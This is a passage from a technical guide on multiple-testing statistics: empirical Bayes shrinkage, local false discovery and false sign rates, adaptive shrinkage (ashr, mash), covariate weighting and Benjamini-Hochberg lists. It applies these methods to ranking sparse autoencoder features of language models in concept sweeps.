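With $\pi_0 = 0.98$, the first factor is 1/49. The second is the Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely the score is for a non-null feature than for a null one. The non-null scores have variance 10, so the Bayes factor is $e^{0.45z^2}/\sqrt{10}$. At $z = 3$ this is 18, the odds of a real effect are 18/49 or 0.37, and the lfdr is 1/1.37, or 0.73. A non-null feature's posterior mean is 0.9 times its score, by the normal-prior formula with $\tau^2 = 9$ and $s^2 = 1$. Multiplying by the probability that the feature is non-null gives the shrunken value:

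| z-score | Bayes factor | lfdr | Mean if non-null | Shrunken value | Value under one normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.96 | 1.8 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 424 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 0.002 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.76 |

A z-score of 3 has a p-value of 0.003, yet nearly three quarters of the features with that score are null. The shrunken value of 0.73 is an average over two quite different possibilities, an effect of zero and an effect of about 2.7, so it is best reported with the lfdr, which is also 0.73 by coincidence. The Bayes factor grows more than a thousandfold between z-scores of 3 and 5, so the shrinkage is severe at 3 and slight at 5.

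Estimating the null proportion from the data also adjusts for the size of the search. In *Bayes and Empirical-Bayes Multiplicity Adjustment in the Variable-Selection Problem*, Scott and Berger (2010) simulated a regression with 10 real predictors and added more and more irrelevant ones. When there were 90 irrelevant predictors, a fixed prior probability of 1/2 for each predictor led to 10 false positives. Estimating that probability from the data eliminated the false positives but also excluded some weaker real predictors. If the researcher replaced the SAE in a sweep with one ten times as wide and all the extra features were null, the null proportion would rise to 0.998, and the lfdr of a feature with a z-score of 4 would rise from 0.10 to 0.54.

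### Adaptive shrinkage

The running example assumes that the non-null effects follow a known normal distribution. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, estimates their distribution as well, using a method called adaptive shrinkage, which is implemented in the R package ashr. The method assumes that the distribution of all true effects has a single peak, at zero. It takes both $\hat\beta_j$ and $s_j$ for each feature, whereas locfdr takes only a z-score.

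The prior is a spike at zero plus a mixture of normal distributions centred on zero:

$$g(\beta) = \pi_0\,\delta_0(\beta) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, N(\beta;\,0,\,\sigma_k^2).$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the spike, and $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_K$ are a fixed grid of standard deviations from very small to very large. Mixing many widths can produce a sharp peak with long tails or a broad hump. Only the weights $\pi_0,\dots,\pi_K$ need to be estimated.

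The program first computes how well each component predicts each estimate. If the true effect comes from component $k$, the estimate follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_k^2 + s_j^2$. Call its density at the observed value $L_{jk}$, with $\sigma_0 = 0$ for the spike. The program then chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{j}\log\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\pi_k L_{jk}\Big) + (\lambda_0 - 1)\log \pi_0 .$$

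The first term is the log-likelihood of all the estimates together, assuming they are independent. The second is a penalty that favours a large null proportion, because underestimating $\pi_0$ makes every lfdr too small. *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage of Functional Effects* (Zhang, Carbonetto and Stephens, 2026) sets $\lambda_0$ to 10, which is equivalent to adding nine features known to be null. Among 10,000 features, the penalty matters only when the data barely distinguish a null feature from one with a tiny effect. Because the grid is fixed, the problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not the global one. Stephens reports that the computation takes about 20 seconds on a laptop for 100,000 tests, with time growing in proportion to the number of tests.

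Finally, the program applies Bayes' rule to each feature. The posterior probability that its effect came from component $k$ is

$$w_{jk} = \frac{\pi_k L_{jk}}{\sum_{l}\pi_l L_{jl}},$$

and its shrunken effect is a weighted average of normal-prior estimates:

$$E[\beta_j \mid \hat\beta_j, s_j] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{jk}\,\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2+s_j^2}\,\hat\beta_j .$$

The posterior weight on the spike, $w_{j0}$, is the lfdr. If the fit recovered the running example exactly, it would put prior weights of 0.98 on the spike and 0.02 on the normal with standard deviation 3, and reproduce the table above.

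The full posterior also gives an interval for each effect. A feature with a z-score of 5 has a 95% interval from 2.6 to 6.4, slightly narrower and lower than the usual 3.0 to 7.0. For a z-score of 4, the interval runs from 0 to 5.4, because the effect has a 10% probability of being zero. If the prior is right, these intervals, unlike ordinary confidence intervals, remain valid for features chosen because they scored highly.

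Using both the estimate and its standard error can change the ranking. Suppose 2% of features have effects with standard deviation 0.15 and the rest have none. One feature has an estimate of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.05, and another has an estimate of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.15. Both have a z-score of 4. The first has an lfdr of 0.10 and shrinks to 0.16, while the second has an lfdr of 0.56 and shrinks to 0.13. A true effect of 0.60 would be four standard deviations from zero even among the real effects, so a large error is a more plausible explanation for the second estimate.

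This assumes that effects are unrelated to their standard errors, which is doubtful for raw differences in activation, since both grow with a feature's activation scale. Stephens allows for such a relationship by letting the prior apply to $\beta_j/s_j^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$ the prior applies to the effects themselves, and with $\alpha = 1$ it applies to the effects in units of their standard errors. Setting $\alpha = 1$ in the example gives both features an lfdr of 0.10 and shrinks their estimates to 0.16 and 0.48. Stephens recommends choosing $\alpha$ by maximum likelihood. The choice matters less for standardised differences such as Cohen's *d*, since features measured on the same documents then have similar standard errors unless their effects are very large.

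### The local false sign rate

The lfdr depends on how many effects are exactly zero, but data cannot distinguish a zero effect from a sufficiently small one. If the 9,800 null features in the running example instead had tiny effects, with a standard deviation of a tenth of a standard error, the variance of their z-scores would be 1.01 instead of 1. The sampling error in that variance is about 0.014, so the two cases would look alike. Yet the true null proportion is 0.98 if those effects are exactly zero and 0 if they are tiny. As Stephens explains, the data put an upper limit on $\pi_0$ but no lower limit, because they cannot rule out that every effect is nonzero, however small. A conservative method therefore has to give an estimate near the upper limit.

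Stephens proposes a different measure, the local false sign rate. It is the probability of being wrong about the direction of an effect after choosing the more likely one:

$$\mathrm{lfsr}_j = \min\{\Pr(\beta_j \ge 0 \mid \text{data}),\ \Pr(\beta_j \le 0 \mid \text{data})\}.$$

If an effect is exactly zero, calling it either positive or negative is an error, so the lfsr is never smaller than the lfdr. If an effect has a 95% probability of being negative, a 3% probability of being zero and a 2% probability of being positive, the lfdr is 0.03 and the lfsr is 0.05.

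The lfsr depends less on the null proportion than the lfdr does, because a tiny effect and a zero effect both leave the sign uncertain. With a symmetric prior, a feature with a z-score of 0 has an lfsr of at least 0.5, while its lfdr can be anything from 0 to 1. For a z-score of 3 in the running example, replacing the exact zeros with tiny effects lowers the lfdr from 0.73 to 0 and the lfsr from 0.73 to 0.28. The lfsr still falls substantially because a guess about the sign of a tiny effect is right more than half the time, whereas any guess about a zero effect counts as wrong. Stephens keeps the spike in the prior because leaving it out makes the lfsr too small if some effects really are zero.

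An effect can have a low lfsr and still be small, because with enough documents the direction of even a trivial difference in activation is clear. A researcher who cares about size can use the posterior to compute the probability that the effect exceeds some minimum.

### Performance in simulations

Stephens tested the method on six distributions of non-null effects, simulating 100 datasets of 1,000 tests for each and varying the true proportion of nulls, $\pi_0$, from 0 to 1. When the true distribution had a single peak at zero, ashr generally overestimated $\pi_0$, as intended, but by less than locfdr and two other packages. Locfdr and the package qvalue in effect treat all scores near zero as null, which leaves a gap there in the distribution of non-null effects. Ashr avoids this gap by assuming that the distribution has a single peak at zero.

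Stephens also checked how often the true effect lay above a lower bound that should hold 95% of the time. The rates were mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. The main exception was a "spiky" distribution, in which many non-null effects were too small to detect. The rate over all tests was then 0.90 with a normal mixture and 0.87 or 0.88 with mixtures of uniform distributions, because the penalty on $\pi_0$ shrank small effects too far. When the true distribution was lopsided, the bounds from symmetric priors held for only 0.84 to 0.86 of the significant positive effects. An asymmetric version of ashr, built from uniform distributions on either side of zero, raised this to 0.92. It seems a sensible choice for a sweep in which real effects are mostly positive, as they may be if features fire for a concept more often than for its absence.

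Another simulation mixed equal numbers of precise measurements, with a standard error of 1, and imprecise ones, with a standard error of 10. The non-null effects had a standard deviation of 1, so the imprecise measurements contained almost no information. With qvalue and locfdr, including them still made the precise measurements look less significant, because the imprecise measurements' p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 and diluted the excess of small p-values. In ashr, an estimate with a large standard error is about equally likely under every plausible effect, so it hardly influences the fitted prior. At the same number of false positives, ashr also found more true effects than ranking by p-value.

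### When a few features carry the concept

No published study seems to have applied any of these estimators to a language model's features. The closest work is by Enkhbayar, who limits the share of false discoveries among SAE features with a different method and does not shrink their effects. We therefore have to judge from the method itself whether ashr's assumptions suit a sweep.

The assumption of a single peak at zero is the most open to doubt. Stephens argues that if an effect of exactly zero is plausible, effects very close to zero should be too, and that larger effects should be progressively rarer. The assumption covers all effects, including undetectable ones, so the detectable effects can form separate positive and negative clusters without contradicting it. Many sweeps probably fit the assumption, since a concept such as positive sentiment is likely to be weakly related to many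 features about topic and style.

A concept could also be represented by a few dedicated features and be almost unrelated to the rest. Suppose 10 of 10,000 features have effects averaging 10 standard errors, with a standard deviation of 1, and all the others are null. The distribution of true effects then has peaks at 0 and 10, with almost nothing in between. A prior with a single peak at 0 has to spread the non-null probability across the gap, for example by giving a weight of 0.001 to a normal distribution centered at 0 with standard deviation 10.

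This does little harm to the dedicated features. A z-score of 10 shrinks only to 9.9. The errors occur in the gap between these features and the bulk, where the fitted prior allows for medium-sized effects that almost never exist. At a z-score of 5, the fitted prior gives an lfdr of 0.04, while the correct value is 0.73. But a z-score between 4.5 and 5.5 would turn up in only about one such sweep in 25. Stephens found a similar result in a simulation with two clearly separated peaks, where ashr slightly underestimated $\pi_0$ and the lfsr suffered less than the lfdr. If the histogram of z-scores has an isolated group far from zero, the researcher should be wary of features between that group and the bulk.

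### How far to trust the fitted prior

Zhang, Carbonetto and Stephens offer a safeguard against underestimating $\pi_0$ when the non-null part of the prior is wrong. They developed it for FASH, a version of adaptive shrinkage for effects that change over time, but note that other empirical Bayes methods could use it. It relies on a property of the Bayes factor. Averaged over null features, $f_1/f_0$ is always 1, because

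$$\int \frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)}\,f_0(z)\,dz = \int f_1(z)\,dz = 1,$$

whatever $f_1$ is. The procedure starts with the features that have the smallest Bayes factors and adds more until the average reaches about 1. The share of features in this set becomes the new estimate of $\pi_0$. Zhang and colleagues prove that as the number of null features grows, the estimate ends up at or above the true value, even if $f_1$ is wrong, provided that $f_0$ is right.

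In their simulations, the adjustment kept the false discovery rate at or below the intended level and reduced power by at most about 5%. It had a larger effect in one analysis of real data, where the number of gene-variant pairs with a significant nonlinear effect over time fell from 159 to 44, out of about a million pairs tested. The adjustment would also noticeably reduce power in a sparse sweep. In the running example, the average Bayes factor reaches 1 only when the set includes every feature with an absolute z-score below about 3.9, and about 156 of the 200 true features fall in that range. The estimate of $\pi_0$ therefore rises from 0.98 to about 0.995, and the lfdr of a feature with a z-score of 4 rises from 0.10 to 0.34. A researcher who kept features with an lfdr of at most 0.2 would find about 37 true ones instead of 46.

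The estimated null proportion can also be too extreme. For regression, Scott and Berger prove that maximum likelihood can estimate the share of real predictors as exactly 0 or 1 even when the evidence only slightly favours that value. In a small sweep with weak signals, an estimate of $\pi_0 = 1$ would likewise give every feature an lfdr of 1, which treats each one as certainly null. Scott and Berger's fully Bayesian alternative places a prior on the proportion and averages over its plausible values.

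In *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) make a broader case for fully Bayesian methods. They object that empirical Bayes uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it, and that it treats the estimated prior as if it were known. This makes intervals too narrow, especially when the data determine the prior poorly. The problem is smaller in large collections. They cite a system for detecting drug side effects in which a full Bayesian analysis would give nearly the same answers, because thousands of drug-event combinations determine the prior closely. A sweep also has thousands of features, but the non-null part of its prior may be estimated from a few dozen or fewer.

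Their more technical objection is that the curve used in Tweedie's formula, a smooth fit to the histogram of z-scores, may not be a density that any prior would produce. The "posterior mean" computed from it may then not be a posterior mean under any model. Polson and colleagues expect this problem to be worst in the tails and where real effects are sparse, which is where a researcher looks for features. In the running example, a bin of width 0.2 near a z-score of 5 should contain between one and two features, too few to estimate the curve's slope reliably.

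Ashr avoids this objection because it estimates the prior itself and derives everything else from it, but the tail of that prior can still be wrong. Polson and colleagues prefer the horseshoe, a prior Polson helped develop. It shrinks small estimates strongly and barely changes very large ones. A normal prior with standard deviation 3 shrinks a z-score of 12 to 10.8, while the horseshoe would leave it close to 12. Ashr can reduce the difference by giving a little weight to a wider normal on its grid. An error in the tail changes the reported size of the largest effects but hardly affects whether those features are judged null.

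For features with borderline scores, the estimated lfsr may be biased. In *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis*, Ignatiadis and Wager (2020) drew 10,000 estimates from each of two known priors, fitted a prior to each set using a spline rather than ashr, and computed 90% confidence intervals for the probability that an effect is positive. The intervals worked well when the true prior had two peaks. When it had one peak and many effects close to zero, they almost never contained the true probability, because they allowed for random error in the fitted prior but not for bias. Adding more features helps only slowly, since even the best possible estimate of an lfsr can have an error that shrinks as slowly as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

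Ignatiadis and Wager construct wider intervals that allow for the worst bias within a class of priors the researcher specifies. They suggest repeating the analysis with different classes to see how much the intervals change. For a sweep, a simpler check is to run ashr with normal and uniform mixtures, and with and without the penalty. If a feature's lfsr changes from 0.05 to 0.2 between runs, its place on the list depends on the choice of prior.

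## Priors that differ by firing rate, layer and concept

Ashr fits one prior to the whole sweep and applies it to every feature. This treats the features as exchangeable, which means that before seeing the estimates, the researcher has no reason to expect a larger effect from one feature than from another. Formally, relabelling the features would leave the joint distribution of their true effects unchanged. Exchangeable features can still have very different true effects, as long as nothing known in advance predicts the differences.

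In a sweep, the prior probably differs with several things known in advance, including how often a feature fires. With 200 documents containing the concept, 200 without it, and only firing recorded, a feature that fires in 4 documents, all with the concept, has a z-score of 2.0. A feature that fires in 40, all with the concept, has a z-score of 7.1. The rarer feature could not have scored higher, however closely it tracks the concept.

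Layer may matter too, since a concept such as sarcasm is probably harder to read from the first layer than from the middle of the network. The size of the SAE may also matter. If two SAEs each have 320 features associated with a concept, those features make up 2% of an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.24% of one with 131,000. Feature splitting could narrow that gap by producing more associated features in the larger SAE.

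### What a single prior costs

Suppose a sweep covers two groups of 10,000 features. In the first group 2% have real effects, and in the second 0.2% do. In both, the real effects have a standard deviation of 3 standard errors, as in the running example. As calculated earlier for these shares, a z-score of 4 means an lfdr of 0.10 in the first group and 0.54 in the second. A single prior fitted to both groups gives 0.18 either way. If the researcher lists every feature with an lfdr of at most 0.2, these are the expected counts:

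| Prior | Group | Smallest z-score listed | True | Null | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for both | 2% real | 3.95 | 42 | 0.8 | 2% |
| One for both | 0.2% real | 3.95 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 15% |
| Separate | 2% real | 3.78 | 46 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Separate | 0.2% real | 4.41 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 3% |

Separate priors add only about three true features. A single prior also works for the list as a whole, because it describes all 20,000 effects correctly on average. But its errors are concentrated in the second group. If a researcher follows up only those features, perhaps because they are rarer and more specific, the share of false discoveries will be nearly five times that of the whole list.

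### Letting effects scale with the standard error

The simplest remedy is ashr's exponent $\alpha$, which lets effects be unrelated to their standard errors ($\alpha = 0$) or grow in proportion to them ($\alpha = 1$). Stephens justifies it with an example from genetics, where genes whose activity varies more between individuals may also show larger effects because they are less tightly constrained.

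In the earlier example of two features with z-scores of 4, the more precise one ranked higher with $\alpha = 0$, and the two tied with $\alpha = 1$. The choice of $\alpha$ can also reverse a ranking. If the more precise feature's estimate is 0.175 instead of 0.20, its z-score falls to 3.5. It then ranks lower than the other feature with $\alpha = 1$, but still ranks higher with $\alpha = 0$, where its lfdr is 0.38 and the other's is 0.56. Stephens shows that when $\alpha = 1$ and the prior is a mixture of normals, ashr always ranks features in the same order as their p-values. In that case, ashr still shrinks the effects and estimates the null proportion.

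The natural value of $\alpha$ depends on the measure of effect. Raw differences in means and their standard errors both grow in step with the activation scale, so $\alpha$ should be near 1 for them. For differences in firing probability, suppose associated features fire three times as often in texts with the concept, whatever their overall rate. Among rare features, the difference then grows in proportion to the firing rate but its standard error grows only with the square root of the rate, which corresponds to $\alpha = 2$. Stephens sees no strong reason to expect either 0 or 1 to be best, and for firing probabilities the search for the most likely value should extend beyond 1.

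The exponent changes the expected size of the real effects but leaves every feature with the same prior probability of being null. It therefore cannot represent the two groups in the table, which differ only in that probability.

### Letting the null proportion depend on a covariate

A covariate here is any known property of a feature, such as its firing rate or layer. The two-groups model extends to a covariate $x$ by letting both the null proportion and the distribution of non-null scores depend on it:

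$$\mathrm{lfdr}(z \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,f_0(z)}{\pi_0(x)\,f_0(z) + (1-\pi_0(x))\,f_1(z \mid x)} .$$

One can estimate how the prior varies by dividing the features into bins and fitting a prior in each. But if the fitted model is wrong, the share of false discoveries may exceed the intended limit. *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing* (Ignatiadis and Huber, 2017) uses the model only to give each feature a weight, a method called independent hypothesis weighting. The weights average 1, and the researcher divides each p-value by its feature's weight before applying a standard procedure for limiting false discoveries. For example, a weight of 2 turns a p-value of 0.002 into 0.001.

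If the weights were learned from the same p-values they adjust, they would favour bins that contained small p-values by chance. The method therefore splits the tests into folds and sets the weights in each fold using only the other folds. Ignatiadis and Huber applied it to about 16 billion pairs of genetic variants and genomic regions, using the distance between variant and region as the covariate and two chromosomes as the folds. They made more than twice as many discoveries as with the same procedure without weights.

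The separate cut-offs in the table correspond to p-values of about 0.00016 and 0.00001, a ratio of 15. Related methods derive weights from the null proportion $\pi_0$ alone, with very different results. The group Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets weights in proportion to $(1-\pi_0)/\pi_0$, which favours the first group by a factor of 10. SABHA uses $1/\pi_0$, which favours it by less than 2%, so its weights have almost no effect when nearly all features are null, as in most sweeps.

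All these methods require the covariate to be independent of the test statistic under the null. In other words, if a feature is null, knowing its covariate must reveal nothing about its p-value. As with the filters discussed earlier, a feature's total number of firings meets this condition approximately, but its number of firings in the concept group does not. (For very rare features, exact p-values cannot be small, so the condition fails, but in the cautious direction.)

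Weighting features by layer can fail if the standard errors are wrong, even though layer is fixed before anyone labels a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that features in deeper layers tend to stay active for longer runs of tokens, so if a researcher treats tokens as independent samples, null features in those layers would have more exaggerated z-scores. The weights would then favour deep layers because their standard errors were more severely underestimated.

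Independent folds are also hard to form. Unlike chromosomes, which are nearly independent, a model's layers depend on each other because each computes its activations from those of the layer before. Fixing the weights in advance, for example from an earlier sweep on different texts, is safer and needs no folds. Ignatiadis and Huber cite work showing that good weights can greatly increase power, while bad ones reduce it only slightly.

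Even valid weights can favour the wrong features for the researcher's purpose. Weights chosen to maximise the number of discoveries favour tests with more power, which Ignatiadis and Huber compare to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. A sweep that uses them could find more features that are common but have small effects, and miss rare ones that track the concept closely.

### The 2019 benchmark

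*A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology* (Korthauer, Kimes and colleagues, 2019) compared two classic methods that use only p-values with six newer ones. Five of the newer methods use a covariate, and the sixth is ashr. In one set of experiments, the researchers drew two groups of 5 or 10 yeast samples from 48 grown under the same condition, then artificially changed the activity of 500 or 2,000 of the 6,553 genes, so they knew which discoveries were false. They also ran simulations with other distributions of effects and test statistics, repeated every setting 100 times, and applied the methods to six kinds of real biological data.

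Covariates generally increased power modestly. The gain grew with the number of tests, the share of real effects and how well the covariate predicted them. Independent hypothesis weighting improved on its unweighted counterpart only when there were at least several thousand tests. A random covariate did little harm, except with AdaPT, which often found fewer true effects than the classic methods. In the real data, an informative covariate occasionally increased the number of discoveries tenfold. The covariates that worked included the share of cells in which a gene was detected, the closest equivalent to a feature's firing rate.

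Ashr was among the most powerful methods, but its false discovery rate exceeded the target in more than 40% of the simulation settings. Many of those settings deliberately broke its assumptions by placing most real effects away from zero, though that alone raised the rate only slightly. The rate also rose when more than 20% of effects were real, and when the test statistics followed a t distribution with 5 or 11 degrees of freedom, even if ashr was given the correct number of degrees of freedom. Few sweeps will have that many real effects, but a sweep built on a dozen templates has about that many degrees of freedom. Korthauer and colleagues tested only ashr's lists of discoveries, so the benchmark does not show how accurate its shrunken effects were.

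They also recommend two checks on a covariate. The first is to plot p-values against the covariate. Small p-values should be more common at some covariate values than at others, which shows that the covariate is informative. The second is to plot separate histograms of the p-values for low, medium and high covariate values. The larger p-values should be spread evenly in each histogram, which suggests independence under the null. The number of genes in a set failed the second check for one type of test because a single active gene makes up a larger share of a small set, so small sets had lower p-values throughout.

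### Sharing information across concepts

A researcher who sweeps the same features for anger, fear and sadness has three estimates per feature, and each may say something about the others. Multivariate adaptive shrinkage, or mash, extends ashr to this case. It needs only an effect and a standard error for each feature and concept. The R package mashr implements it, with this prior for a feature's vector of true effects:

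$$\boldsymbol\beta_j \sim \sum_k\sum_l \pi_{kl}\,N(\mathbf 0,\ \omega_l U_k).$$

The numbers $\omega_l$ are a fixed grid of sizes, like the grid in ashr. Each matrix $U_k$ describes a pattern of effects across the concepts. A matrix of ones means the three effects are equal, and a matrix with a single 1 in the top-left corner means the feature responds only to anger. The identity matrix means the effects vary independently. The program estimates how common each pattern is, then computes a posterior mean and an lfsr for each feature and concept.

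Suppose 97% of features are null for all three concepts, 1.5% have equal effects on all three, and 0.5% respond to each concept alone. Then 2% of features have a real effect for anger, as in the running example. If real effects have a standard deviation of 3 standard errors and the errors are independent, a z-score of 3 for anger can mean very different things:

| z-scores for anger, fear, sadness | lfdr for anger | Shrunken effect for anger |
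|---|---|---|
| 3.0, others not measured | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3.0, 2.5, 2.8 | 0.006 | 2.65 |
| 3.0, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.24 |

The errors are unlikely to be independent if all three labels apply to the same texts. For a null feature, the correlation between two z-scores is then roughly the correlation between the two labels, because when the feature happens to fire more in angry texts, some of those texts are also sad. If the labels correlate at 0.5, the lfdr in the second row should be 0.54 instead of 0.006. Stephens (2023), in *Accounting for correlations among measurements*, warns that ignoring such correlations can cause false positives. With mashr, the researcher can supply a correlation matrix or estimate one from the features that have no strong z-score.

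The estimates also depend on which patterns the model includes. A feature with z-scores of 5, 5 and 0 fits none of the patterns in the example, but is closest to equal effects. The model would therefore give it an effect of about 3.2 for sadness, with an lfdr of 0.01, even though its z-score for sadness is 0. Adding independent effects as a pattern for 0.1% of features reduces that estimate to 0.4.

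Mashr can also learn patterns from the data, usually from the features with the strongest effects. But it must estimate the proportions of the patterns from all the features or a large random sample, a requirement the mashr documentation calls "the Crucial Rule". Otherwise it underestimates how many features are null and shrinks too little. The documentation's simulated example has 2,000 units and five conditions, with a quarter of the units null. The fit estimated the null share at 37%, an error on the cautious side.

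Learned patterns become less reliable as the number of concepts grows. Yang, Carbonetto and colleagues (2024), in *Improved methods for empirical Bayes multivariate multiple testing and effect size estimation*, simulated 10,000 units with 5 conditions and 1,000 units with 50 conditions. A penalty that pulls each pattern towards independent effects of equal size improved power and accuracy with 50 conditions and did no harm with 5. They advise against patterns that force all effects to keep fixed ratios, because strong evidence about one condition then determines the sign in every other. In a sweep, only features with real effects help estimate the patterns, so 10,000 features may provide just a few hundred useful examples.

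Mash can help with concepts that yield no significant results when analysed alone. *Genetic Associations in Four Decades of Multienvironment Trials Reveal Agronomic Trait Evolution*, a study of common beans, applied it to about 45,000 genetic variants and 20 traits, 12 of which had shown no significant associations when analysed separately. The equivalent in a sweep would be to analyse a concept that has few labelled texts together with related concepts that have many.

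### Small groups and late choices

Dividing the features more finely leaves less data for each prior. In a group of 500 null features, there is a 21% chance that at least one has a z-score beyond 3.5, and a prior fitted to that group alone may then wrongly include real effects. The benchmark by Korthauer and colleagues included a method that fits a separate model in each of 20 bins. They required at least 200 tests per bin, the minimum recommended by the method's software, but the false discovery rate was still substantially too high with 10,000 tests in all, or 500 per bin. *Adjusting for gene-specific covariates to improve RNA-seq analysis* (Jeon, Lim and colleagues, 2023) avoids fixed bins by estimating each gene's null probability from the 2,000 genes with the most similar covariate values.

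If 0.2% of features have real effects, even a group of 2,000 contains only four, too few to estimate a distribution. It is then better to let only the null proportion vary between groups and estimate the distribution of real effects from the whole sweep. As a similar safeguard, independent hypothesis weighting penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring bins and sets the penalty by cross-validation, so the weights often stay equal when the covariate is uninformative.

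Choosing the groups after seeing the results is a separate danger. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32,768 features in the SAEs that Patel and colleagues used. If every feature were null and their errors were independent, each layer would contain about two features with z-scores beyond 4 on average, but in 86% of sweeps at least one layer would contain five or more. A researcher who gave that layer its own prior because of its high count would be using the same chance excess twice, first to pick the layer and then to lower the lfdr of its features. Correlated features make such high counts more common.

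The researcher should therefore fix the groups before computing any scores, or choose them using one set of texts and run the sweep on another. Ignatiadis and Huber cite a finding that splitting the samples to learn weights gives less power than running an unweighted test on all of them. The lost power matters when labelled texts are scarce, but much less when the researcher can collect more.

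## Choosing a list of features with a bounded share of errors

A sweep usually ends in a list of features to examine, so the researcher has to decide how far down the ranking to go. Some standard rules bound the probability of any false discovery, while others bound the average share of false discoveries or their number. The rules also differ in how much correlation between features they allow, which matters because features scored on the same texts are rarely independent.

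### Ruling out any error

The Bonferroni correction limits the familywise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one false discovery. To keep this rate at 5% or less among $m$ features, the researcher reports only those with a p-value of at most $0.05/m$. Each null feature has at most a $0.05/m$ chance of passing, and the probability that at least one passes cannexceed the sum of these chances, which is at most 0.05. This bound holds regardless of how the features are correlated.

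In the running example, with 9,800 null features and 200 true ones, the Bonferroni p-value threshold is 0.000005, or a z-score of 4.56 in either direction. About 30 of the true features pass. Bonferroni suits a study in which each reported feature becomes a separate public claim. Someone choosing features for further tests would usually accept a few false ones to get more true ones.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

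Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995 to limit the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. This is the share of null features on the list, averaged over repetitions of the study, with an empty list counted as zero. For a target rate $q$, their procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le qk/m$.
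3. Report the $k$ features with the smallest p-values.

Suppose four of ten features have p-values of 0.004, 0.021, 0.028 and 0.035, and the other six have p-values above 0.3. With $q = 0.10$ the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. The second p-value exceeds its limit, but the fourth does not, so the procedure reports all four features. Bonferroni at 10% would report only the first.

The condition in step 2 is the same as $m\,p_{(k)}/k \le q$. The left side is Steinfatt's ratio of expected to observed passes, so the procedure picks the longest list for which that ratio is at most $q$.

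In the running example, a target of 10% puts the cut at a z-score of about 3.42. The list has about 62 features, of which 6 are null and 56 are true. This is nearly twice as many true features as the Bonferroni correction yields.

John Storey's q-value attaches the same information to each feature. It is the lowest estimated FDR of any list that includes the feature:

$$q_i = \min_{t \ge p_i} \frac{\hat\pi_0\, m\, t}{\#\{j : p_j \le t\}} .$$

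The formula differs from the Benjamini-Hochberg ratio only by the factor $\hat\pi_0$, an estimate of the null proportion. Null p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so dividing the number of p-values above 0.5 by $m/2$ gives this estimate. In the running example it is 0.987, so the q-values hardly differ from the Benjamini-Hochberg ratios. The adjustment matters when a large share of the features have real effects, which is unlikely in a sweep.

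### The weakest features on the list

A q-value of 0.10 is easy to misread as a 10% probability that the feature is null. That probability is the lfdr, which is much higher near the cut:

| z-score | p-value | q-value | lfdr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 3.42 | 0.0006 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4.0 | 0.00006 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 5.0 | 0.0000006 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

The q-value averages over every feature with a score at least as high, while the lfdr describes features with exactly that score. About 23 features on the list have z-scores above 5, and practically all of them are true. Another 19 have z-scores between 4 and 5, and we expect 0.6 of them to be null. The remaining 20 have z-scores between 3.42 and 4, and we expect 5.5 of them to be null. The strong features keep the average at 10%, even though the weakest feature on the list is almost as likely to be null as true.

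A researcher who sets aside the strongest features as obvious and follows up only the last 20 should therefore expect 27% of those 20 to be false. Obvious features also lower the cut for all the others. Suppose SAE training had split the concept more finely, adding 40 features with very high scores to the sweep. The cut would fall to about 3.26 and admit about ten more borderline features, half of them null.

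Someone who has estimated a prior can sort the features from lowest to highest lfdr and extend the list for as long as its average lfdr stays at or below the target. If the prior is correct, this average is the expected share of null features on the list. In the running example, this method gives almost the same list as Benjamini-Hochberg. The two methods differ when features have different standard errors or priors, because lfdrs and p-values then rank the features differently. Stephens averages the lfsr in the same way.

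This rule is only as reliable as the fitted prior, whereas Benjamini-Hochberg requires only valid p-values and a suitable form of dependence among them. In the benchmark by Korthauer and colleagues, ashr's lists often exceeded their target error rate.

Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2023), in *The edge of discovery*, argue for judging each entry separately. If a false discovery does $\omega$ times as much harm as a true one does good, a feature belongs on the list only if its lfdr is at most $1/(1+\omega)$. With $\omega = 9$, the limit is 0.1. The Benjamini-Hochberg list at 10% then has almost no net value, because its 6 null features nearly cancel its 56 true ones. Stopping at a z-score of 4 leaves 41 true features and 0.6 null ones, for a net value of about 36 true features.

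Soloff and colleagues also propose a procedure that needs no fitted prior. It reports the $k$ features with the smallest p-values, choosing the $k$ that minimises $p_{(k)} - \ell k/m$. If the features are independent and smaller p-values always mean stronger evidence, the probability that the last feature on the list is null is exactly $\pi_0 \ell$. They expect users to choose a higher value for $\ell$ than for $q$, since someone who accepts a 10% FDR already accepts a higher chance of error in the last entry. When they reproduced Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 simulations, the last discovery in some of them was false more than 30% of the time at a target FDR of 5%.

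### When Benjamini-Hochberg is valid

For independent p-values, Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the FDR is at most $\pi_0 q$. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended this bound to a form of positive dependence, which roughly requires that a larger p-value for any null feature never makes large p-values less likely for the other features. One-sided tests on normally distributed z-scores meet this condition if no null feature is negatively correlated with any other feature.

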